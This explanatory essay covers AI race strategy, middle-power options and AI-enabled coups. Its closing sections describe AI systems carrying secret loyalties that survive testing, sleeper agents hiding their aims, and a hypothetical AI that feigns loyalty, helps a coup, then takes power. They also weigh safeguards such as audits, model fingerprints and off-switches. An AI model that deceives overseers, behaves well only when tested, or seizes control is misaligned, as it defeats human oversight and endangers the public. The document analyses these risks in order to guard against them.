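If a race is so dangerous, governments might agree not to have one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the common assumption that such an agreement would collapse because each country would be better off cheating. Supporters of a race already believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same beliefs make racing a mistake.

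A rival with nuclear weapons would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman say the United States could avoid serious danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or expected to win. Rivals that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat them. The data centres would be too large to hide. Rivals that expected to win would have to be so close behind that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing.

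Rivals might steal the system through espionage instead of attacking, but then the leader would gain little from building it first. If they cannot steal it, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military force. The game shows what its players thought plausible, so it is only weak evidence of how real governments would act.

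Game theorists distinguish between a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs for one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
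| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let *r* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*r* on average, and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. The state should hold back if *r* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, an agreement would survive even if inspections were far from perfect. But if shared restraint were worth only 3, *r* would have to be above 50%.

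The argument depends most on the payoff of 2 for racing alone and winning. It is low because Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to face a serious risk of war, of losing control of its system, and of losing its democracy to whoever runs the project. A government that thought it could avoid all three might rate a win at 12. It would then prefer to race whether or not its rival held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether countries face a trust dilemma therefore depends partly on what their leaders believe, and reassurance is least likely to work on leaders who overrate their own competence.

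Even leaders who recognise the danger might race if they distrust their rivals. In an example from the paper, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and they consider that outcome as bad as losing control. They therefore build it, despite the risk to humanity. If inspections convinced them that China was less than 10% likely to build it, they would do better to hold back.

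Inspections have often been an obstacle to arms control. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that inspectors must see enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Meeting both conditions is very hard for AI in general, because armies and hospitals may use the same programs. Katzke and Futerman think it would be easier for superintelligence, since training one would take the largest data centres, and a country could keep these separate from its military computers. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or methods of training across many sites, could make inspection harder. Their case for a treaty therefore has the same weakness as the case for MAIM, because both depend on projects being large enough for outsiders to find.

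### Three dangers of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) warns that a country that races could lose to a rival, start a war, or help bring about a future in which humans no longer control AI. The paper is mainly about the United States and China.

People who call for a race often overlook the danger of losing it. At most one country can win. If China is not yet trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible, an American race might persuade it to start, creating the rival the United States fears. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing, and they trace most talk of a race to people in the United States, including technology companies that stand to benefit. China could still be racing in secret.

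War could start through miscalculation as well as deliberate preventive attack. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure how much military strength an AI system adds, so two sides might both expect to win. One side might also go to war without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. A weaker nuclear power that feared a sudden strike might let AI decide when to launch its missiles, which would leave less time to correct a mistake.

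Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack to stop a rival's project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. A cyberattack might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and the temptation would be greater if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan makes the problem worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

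The danger of losing control of AI has no close parallel in earlier arms races. Building a powerful system takes less time and effort than building one that reliably does what its owners want, so countries in a hurry may neglect safety. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey cited in the paper found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build AGI, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns.

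Katzke and Futerman point out that to dominate every rival, a system would probably have to improve too fast for anyone else to keep up. Its own developers might then lose control of it, because the methods they used to control one version might not work on a much more capable one a few weeks later. Slower progress would give developers more time to make the system safe, but also give other countries more time to catch up.

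Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries could share safety research even if they could not agree on anything else. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. The United States benefited because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A country that lost control of a superintelligence would similarly endanger its rivals.

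### The case for racing anyway

These arguments leave open what a country should do if it thinks restraint will fail. If a rival builds superintelligence anyway, a government that held back will have given up its influence over the result without preventing it. Even Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. A treaty might then only delay superintelligence, and whoever eventually built it might be less careful or less humane than the people who could have built it first.

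Aschenbrenner adds that a large lead could make AI safer. A country two years ahead of its rival could spend six months on safety at the most dangerous stage and still finish first, which would be impossible with a lead of only two weeks. The leader could also use its strong position to persuade others to accept international safety rules. This is the best argument for racing, because it accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and offers a way to reduce the danger.

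Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes a lot. China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow it, without unacceptable losses. It would also have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

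A lead long enough to leave time for safety work is also long enough to frighten rivals into sabotage or war, while a shorter, less frightening lead leaves little time for that work. Racing therefore makes the most sense when a rival is already racing, nobody can inspect its work, and the leader can protect its own project. If the rival has not started to race, or would accept inspections, racing wastes a good chance of avoiding the problem.

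### What rivals might do about Sweden or Russia

These writers mostly have the United States and China in mind, so what follows about Sweden and Russia is inference.

Sweden would be much easier to stop than Russia. It depends on foreign companies for advanced chips, and the United States and its allies could cut off the supply before anyone had to sabotage a data centre. It also has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the simplified calculation, with a 30% chance of success and ten later periods, a rival that expected a penalty of 1 for attacking Sweden would attack.

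Friendly governments would probably apply most of the pressure on Sweden. The United States could threaten to withhold chips or military protection unless Sweden let inspectors into the laboratory, so it would not need to bomb the country. Russia would have fewer peaceful options. An open attack on Sweden could lead to war with the rest of NATO, so Russia would be more likely to try theft and secret sabotage. But other NATO members might be less eager to defend a Swedish project they also feared.

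Sweden's promises would be more believable at first because it would need foreign chips and protection, so other countries could punish it for breaking its word. If it later no longer needed them, only goodwill would hold it to its promises. Its allies would therefore have good reason to ask for a share in the project early.

Russia would be harder to stop because an open attack on its data centres could start a nuclear war. If a rival's loss from such an attack were 5 instead of 1, the same calculation would lead it to leave Russia alone. Other governments would be more likely to tighten chip controls and attack Russian computers in secret. But if Russia trained its AI on computers that its armed forces also used, its commanders might mistake sabotage of the AI for the beginning of an attack on their nuclear weapons.

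Rivals would also expect Russia to be less generous than Sweden, so they would have a stronger motive to stop it, though trying would be more dangerous. The American government might accept a greater risk of war to stop a Russian superintelligence than a Swedish one.

Russia could also be the country that strikes first. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as an example of a state with a weak AI industry that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best systems. If Russian leaders became convinced that a foreign superintelligence would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a reason to use those weapons, or threaten to, while they still worked.

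## What weaker states could do

Most countries could not win a race to superintelligence or safely sabotage the leader. Some of them are middle powers such as Japan, Canada and Sweden, which have some wealth or influence but no leading AI developer. They could trade their support for access to the leader's AI, withhold supplies the leader needs, build a model together, join the leader's project, or seek an agreement that binds everyone. All five options work only as long as the leader wants something these countries have, and that may not be long.

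In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its most advanced systems, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both systems for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

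### Trading support for access

In an essay for Forethought's newsletter, Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence first, after which the United States might produce 99% of the world's output. His plan for other democracies relies on the fact that America cannot be sure of beating China. Its allies supply it with chips, chipmaking equipment, and diplomatic and military support. Davidson thinks they should keep doing so in return for guaranteed access to the best AI and to new military technology.

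The allies also need an answer if the United States says no. Davidson can find only one credible option, which is to side with China and sell it the chips and equipment that now go to America. He admits that few politicians would consider this today. He also suggests that allies could make a cut-off more costly for American companies by hosting their data centres, investing in the companies and becoming large customers. Later, allies could demand kill switches to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

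If access did not protect them, the allies would insist that America build a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. Davidson sees a serious problem with this demand, because the AI's refusal would bind Americans only if they could never retrain it, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on. They would therefore have to give up political and military power to it permanently. Inspectors would also have to judge whether the AI could win a struggle against its owners, which they could not learn from its training alone.

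Davidson warns that the allies will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so he wants them to press their demands from the start. The bargain would weaken once it succeeded, as alliances against a common rival do, so the allies would need firm commitments before China fell far behind. Some of them could not convincingly threaten to arm China. Taiwan, for example, would hardly do so to punish the United States.

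### Withholding supplies

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues think that what middle powers should do depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. Fast progress and a large gap would give the United States the motive and the ability to restrict its best systems. In that case, a middle power would benefit most from controlling a chokepoint, meaning a product that the AI industry needs and can hardly get elsewhere. They find chokepoints useful in almost every future they consider.

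ASML has the best-known chokepoint in the chip supply chain, because no other company makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the circuits of advanced chips. But according to the blogger guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, ASML has given Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and has mostly attracted American pressure. The United States can always retaliate in another area where Europe has more to lose, such as defence, finance or trade.

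The blogger proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and demand access together. The Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its chipmaking equipment, and Canada and Norway their energy. The coalition could later build its own AI if it held, and its members would have lost little by trying if it fell apart. The United States would still try to win members over one at a time.

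Brookings advises against using supplies as a threat, because this would invite a confrontation in which Washington could attach conditions to chip sales or use its security relationships to discourage members. It would prefer that both sides treat their dependence on each other as a reason for restraint. This is sensible advice for dealing with a government that considers its allies, but it would have done little in June, when, according to the policy writer Anton Leicht, the American government did not seriously consider the effect on them.

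The United States is also organising the same suppliers itself. On 15 November 2026, it and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains under an American-led initiative called Pax Silica. An American official expected Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands to sign a week later, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). In August, Reuters had reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. Nobody outside the department knew whether it would send the letter, but the wording could cover a coalition of American allies as easily as one led by China.

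An embargo also works slowly. A leader that can no longer buy ASML's machines keeps the chips it already has and is hurt only when it needs new factories. If its intelligence explosion takes a few months, it may have a superintelligence before then that could help it make its own machines. Suppliers therefore have the most leverage before the explosion begins, when their governments may still doubt that one is coming.

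### A shared model for $500 billion

Countries that cannot rely on the leader could build an equally good system themselves. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks no middle power could do this alone. The coalition he considers most likely is the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea, which depend more on good relations with Washington. Under his plan, a small group of founders would run the project like a private AI company, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it.

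He estimates the cost over four years as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, regions and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI sector | $25 billion |
| Renting computers until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
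| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht bases the largest cost, computing capacity, on what one major American laboratory already plans to build. The project would serve fewer customers than such a laboratory but might do more research, so he assumes it needs about as much capacity. That means around three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which would draw as much power as five or six nuclear reactors produce. Including the buildings and a premium for inexperience, each chip would cost nearly $100,000. He says his numbers may be far off but are probably the right order of magnitude.

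The staff budget includes $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other employees and $10 billion to replace the shares recruits would forfeit by leaving American companies. The figure for senior researchers looks too high, because 150 people at the proposed $5–8 million a year would cost $3–5 billion over four years. Correcting this would lower the total by only about 1%.

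The coalition could afford $125 billion a year, but Sweden alone could not, since the full $500 billion is about three-quarters of its annual GDP. Leicht mocks the idea that "you can build AGI in a coworking space in Stockholm". Governments would have to provide most of the money, with no assurance that the project would succeed or find customers. Brookings, discussing a different project of similar cost, notes that existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions, and that changes to the EU's budget need the consent of every member state. Five American technology companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, though Leicht argues that much of this pays for serving billions of users, which his project would not have to do at first.

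Money may not solve the project's talent problem for long. The project would hire researchers from American laboratories partly for their skill and partly for the methods they had learned there. Leicht calls this a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. Such hiring will work less well as laboratories divide their secrets among smaller groups and leave more of the research to AI. The project would also need American AI agents to write its code until it had agents of its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

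The hardest objection is that the United States could forbid Nvidia to sell chips to the coalition. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that America controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the coalition could not easily rent capacity instead. Leicht suggests threatening to withhold ASML's machines in response, which would also give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the project. But if the coalition uses its best leverage to protect its own project, it cannot also trade that leverage for access to American systems.

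The project may also come too late. Leicht thinks it might produce a leading model about two years after its launch if all went well, but the leader could go through an intelligence explosion before then. He sees little point in a cheaper project that stays a few months behind, because countries can import better models if America shares them and remain vulnerable if it does not. This seems too strict, since a slightly worse model could keep hospitals and air defences running during another cut-off like the one in June, even if it could not protect a country from a superintelligence.

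Leicht himself concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". Governments have taken much smaller steps. According to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, Canada has joined the EU's shared supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers access to Jupiter, a German machine that ranks fifth in the world. The article cites Leicht, who regards such pooling as an obvious step but says both partners still depend on the United States.

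### Joining the leader's project

A country could instead ask for a share of the project most likely to win. The case for doing so is stronger if that project might end up ruling the world, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues it might. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what its systems are for and who has the last word when their instructions are unclear.
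2. A large intelligence explosion turns those systems into superintelligence and gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others quickly stop it.
3. The project's governing board can then decide what happens to everyone else, including whether to give any power back.

The board would thus become a world government in practice, even if its members had only set out to manage a research programme. Forethought presents this as one of several possibilities. AI progress might be too slow for it, or competitors might catch up.

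A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A national government has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking unless it gave them the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Political scientists call this balancing, in which weaker states combine to limit a stronger one.

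A project run by several governments would be harder to balance against, because it would have more military power, could include every important supplier of chips and chipmaking equipment, and would leave fewer strong countries outside it. It might also be safer for the people it came to rule. If one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, but only if they had real control. A Canadian vote on the board might be worth very little if all the computers were in Nevada, guarded by American soldiers.

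Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies with temporary rules, which its members would renegotiate after a set number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under such rules. Each country's votes would reflect its size at the start but would not rise if its population later grew. Otherwise a country could win control by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens.

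The argument for leaving out other countries rests partly on a calculation about moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while including the rest of humanity would then multiply it by only eighty. The arithmetic is correct, but the billions of people left out would have good reason to reject it as a measure of what they had lost.

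Weaker states would also have reason to fear the coalition, because they could not resist it. Forethought thinks outsiders might steal the model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. To prevent this, the coalition should give them large benefits and believable assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. But like any rising state, it would face a commitment problem, because it could break its promises once it grew stronger.

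A country that wants to join an AI project has the most to offer while the project still needs its money, chips, electricity or protection. Once the system works, the members have little need to admit newcomers, though they could still do so out of kindness.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when no other country had the atomic bomb, the United States offered to share control of atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect the harmless ones. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only in stages, after the system of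 control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later by proposing that governments instead start by banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority, and it saw foreign ownership and inspection of its industry as an attack on its sovereignty. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before it could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building some.

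The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, and the negotiations produced no agreement.

Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan of this kind. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had supplied him with American designs, so he could expect to have one within a few years. The nine bombs in the American arsenal were too few to force him to change his mind. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations, which did not help it appear willing to give them up.

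A first builder of advanced AI would face the same dispute over who goes first. Suppose Sweden promised to share its system once international inspectors controlled every large data centre. Other countries would have to expose their own projects while Sweden kept its lead, with only Sweden's good faith to protect them. They might trust the offer more if foreign engineers already worked on the system and some of its computers were abroad.

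AI would make some of this harder. Inspectors can watch a uranium mine, but a thief could carry a copy of an AI system on a few storage drives. Baruch's proposal also took more than six months to reach a vote, and in that time a lead in AI could disappear or become decisive. On the other hand, a country with no hope of catching up would have a worse alternative to a deal than Stalin did, so it might accept terms that he refused.

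### Talks and binding limits in late 2026

A binding limit on AI would forbid something specific, let each side check on the other, and penalize cheating. The United States and China had not announced one by early December 2026, although they had talked about AI more than before.

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 25 September, when Xi was in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ mainly in that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".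 In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This sounds more like a limit than anything in the September announcement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from the meeting, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific military restriction, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither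 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

Even a strict version of the Shenzhen understanding would let both countries build superintelligence as fast as they liked. Bessent said it would not affect their competition, and his government had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Putin took part in a three-way statement with Trump and Xi, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) does not list AI among the statement's subjects. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December.

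Middle powers have had more success with companies than with the two leading governments. In November, Canada, France, Norway and several other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing and to give early warning of dangers. The declaration is not binding, and neither the United States nor China has signed it.

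A weaker state cannot impose a binding limit on the leaders, and the leaders may never find a convenient time to accept one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer. A country that feels its lead is too small will want to enlarge it first, and once the lead is decisive, it no longer needs a treaty. The best chance for an agreement may come while both sides still think they could lose. Middle powers could then make their supplies conditional on an agreement and offer inspectors whom both sides might accept.

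### Sweden as winner and as bystander

Applying these options to Sweden and Russia is again a matter of inference.

If Sweden were about to build advanced AI first, its allies could ask for a share in the project in return for chips, money and protection. Sweden would probably find it hard to accept votes in proportion to population, because it has about 2.4% of the EU's population and would have almost no say in a system it had invented. It might hold out for a fifth of the votes and a veto over military uses. But it would have good reason to settle early, because a joint European project would be much harder for the United States or Russia to stop than a Swedish one. The allies would need some of the computers on their own territory and their own engineers inside the project, because a seat on a committee in Stockholm would not be enough to protect them.

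Russia would then face a stronger coalition. Sweden and its partners could offer Russia cheap medicines, energy technology and access to less dangerous systems, but would have trouble proving that they would leave it alone. Baruch's experience suggests that Russia would ask them to give something up first.

If Russia were winning and Sweden were a bystander, Davidson's bargain would not work, because Russia does not need Sweden's support the way America needs its allies' support. EU sanctions already block much of Sweden's trade with Russia, so Sweden could offer to restore that trade but could hardly threaten to cut it off.

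Sweden would have to act through its allies. It could help them keep advanced chips out of Russia, and it could support an American or European attempt to catch up in return for guaranteed access to the resulting AI. It has land and electricity for data centres, and Leicht names Scandinavia as one of the places where a joint project could get electricity quickly. These measures would take years. If the Russian lead became clear only a few months before it was decisive, Sweden's main protection would be the nuclear weapons of its NATO allies, for as long as they deterred Russia.

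China might matter more than Sweden's allies in that case. Russia buys many goods from China that it can no longer get from the West, and the Chinese government would probably not want to live under Russian rule. A Chinese threat to cut off electronics would therefore influence the Russian government far more than a Swedish one. European governments might have to offer China something in return, such as the chipmaking machines they now refuse to sell it.

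## Who inside the winning country would hold the power

A country's decisions are made by people who may disagree with each other. If a Swedish laboratory built a superintelligence, the prime minister, the parliament, the generals and the laboratory's chief executive might all want different things from it. If the system obeyed only the chief executive, the Swedish parliament could promise to share it with Norway but could not ensure that the promise was kept. Russia's president usually gets his way, but he too depends on many people to carry out his decisions.

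### Why rulers need other people

A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state, and workers to supply the goods and taxes that support both. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Officials ignored his orders, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

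Most resistance is quiet. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson gives the example of a president who orders mass surveillance of doubtful legality. Officials would probably question the order and carry it out slowly.

A plot is also harder to keep secret when it needs more people. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is then about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If it needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

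People can't be relied on to refuse to help someone seize or keep power. Stalin found enough people to run his prisons, and plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions can be enough for a coup if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

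AI could do the work of people who might refuse orders. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, argues that autocracies today can only be as repressive as the people carrying out their orders will allow, and that powerful AI would remove this limit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates that by 2030 a leading AI project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Since the copies would never sleep, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain, an efficiency nobody has yet achieved for work of this kind.

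In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes control of a state, relying on AI in place of human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three conditions that would make such a coup more likely: AI systems that obey a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

### AI that obeys existing leaders

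A government could build dangerously obedient AI without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a country buys robot soldiers while tensions with a rival are rising. The generals are in a hurry, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody says which comes first if they conflict. If he later orders the robots to close parliament, they might do it, although many human soldiers would refuse.

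Obedient AI could also help a leader who has no robots. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax authority has enough staff to examine only one company in a hundred. With AI, it could examine them all, and a leader could have it prosecute only those his opponents own. Each prosecution might be lawful, and no official would be in a position to leak the list of targets.

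Training AI to put the law first helps in clear cases, but leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the courts, the parliament and the president may disagree about what the law is. A leader could also use AI to write a persuasive legal argument for an illegal order. Training AI soldiers to refuse orders more readily would create a different danger, because the machines would then be deciding which government to obey.

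### AI with secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army or the civil service but advances someone else's interests when it matters. A foreign government might want such a system, but Forethought considers the head of an AI company most likely to be responsible for one.

A Stockholm company could replace its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. He could then tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it and pass the loyalty on. Some years later, the Swedish armed forces might buy a descendant of these systems to control their drones. Even careful testing might miss the loyalty, because the tampering happened long before and the system would be able to behave well during a test.

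Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that such deception is still basic and easy to discover. Inserting a secret loyalty into a major system would also take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. The danger grows once AI does that work, because there would be no colleagues to notice it.

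Detection methods will improve too, and finding a secret loyalty may be no harder than inserting one. The difficulty depends largely on who is looking. An outside auditor with last year's AI and no access to the training data would have little chance of finding a loyalty that a company had inserted using this year's AI.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

If everyone had equally good AI, a group that tried to take over the state would face opponents with the same advantages. But Forethought expects access to become more concentrated in two ways.

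The number of leading AI projects may fall because the largest training runs are getting more expensive, an intelligence explosion could leave most competitors behind, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Development was already fairly concentrated in April 2025, when only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

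Fewer people inside each project may also have access to the strongest models. Many researchers now need these models for their work, but if AI takes over that work, a company can restrict access to a few executives. A chief executive could demand a version without safety restrictions or monitoring, arguing that these slow him down, and a head of state could demand the same, citing national security.

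Companies sometimes have good reasons to restrict access. In Gultasli's interview, Davidson points to Anthropic's Mythos. The company trained it to write software, and it turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking, so Anthropic held back a wide release. That was a sensible precaution against criminals, but Davidson worries that companies following the same reasoning could eventually leave an enormously powerful technology in the hands of a few hundred or a few thousand people.

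A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could get superhuman help with conventional politics, such as winning elections and finding loopholes in the constitution. The group might also use AI to deceive the people who could stop it. Coups often succeed because everyone believes they have already succeeded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and conspirators who control it use it to tell them all that the rest of the army supports the coup. The soldiers stay in their barracks, so the conspirators don't need robot soldiers.

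The three conditions can also reinforce each other. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine an American government project run by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then uses it to make every later system secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect this. The armed forces deploy the systems, and when the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. He thinks he is preventing a disaster, which makes the story more believable than one about a man who had always wanted to be a dictator.

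### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends safeguards for both developers and governments. The main ones are these:

| Danger | What developers could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys one leader | Train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup | Divide command of military AI, so that nobody controls enough of it for a coup |
| AI has secret loyalties | Let independent auditors examine the models, training data and code | Buy military AI from several suppliers that rely on different AI projects |
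| A few people have exclusive access | Share capabilities with employees, auditors and other trusted groups | Give the legislature the expertise to oversee AI projects, and avoid merging them into one |

Security against secret loyalties has to work against a company's own executives, who are most able to override it. A company could give different teams control of different stages of development, even after AI could do all of them. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If somebody later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. This check would not reveal a loyalty that was there from the start, so auditors would still need to see how the company trained the model.

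Sharing works better for some abilities than for others. A system that gives excellent political advice could go to all parties, and probably to the public. Publishing a system that designs weapons would help terrorists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that several government bodies oversee such a system, so that it is neither public nor under one person's control. For armed robots, they also suggest a human-controlled off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, they propose that a country's AI weapons never fire on its own citizens.

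Someone still has to decide what the rules mean in unclear cases, and that person might gain the power the rules were supposed to divide. If AI systems follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people can have secret intentions. If the systems defer to a committee, the committee can stage a coup. A supreme court that claimed the powers of parliament would get no help from human soldiers, but AI systems trained to accept every ruling might obey it. If the systems interpret the text themselves, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution and recommends testing the rules on as many strange cases as possible in advance.

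A leader who wants more power has an obvious reason to remove safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and other powerful people would defend arrangements that protect them. Davidson et al. also expect many would-be dictators to be opportunists who would act only if an easy opportunity arose. This second point is more convincing than the first, because governments can put heavy pressure on companies, as Washington did when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its best systems. A contract therefore protects the public only while courts and legislators are willing to enforce it.

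### Reasons to doubt that a coup would work

Other companies, the courts, opposition parties, the press and most of the army would lose from a coup and so have reason to stop one, and some of them might have AI of their own. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that existing institutions might be enough to keep power distributed. This argument against the risk is strong if several projects have similar abilities, but weaker if one project is far ahead or if events move so fast that opponents find out too late.

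Unreliable AI might also discourage a coup, because a conspirator who is unsure whether his robots will obey him has to worry that they will turn on him next. But an untrustworthy AI can appear trustworthy. Forethought considers the case of a system that pretends to be loyal, helps its owner seize the state and then takes power itself. Fear of unreliable AI deters cautious conspirators, but a reckless one could cause a loss of control over AI as well as a coup.

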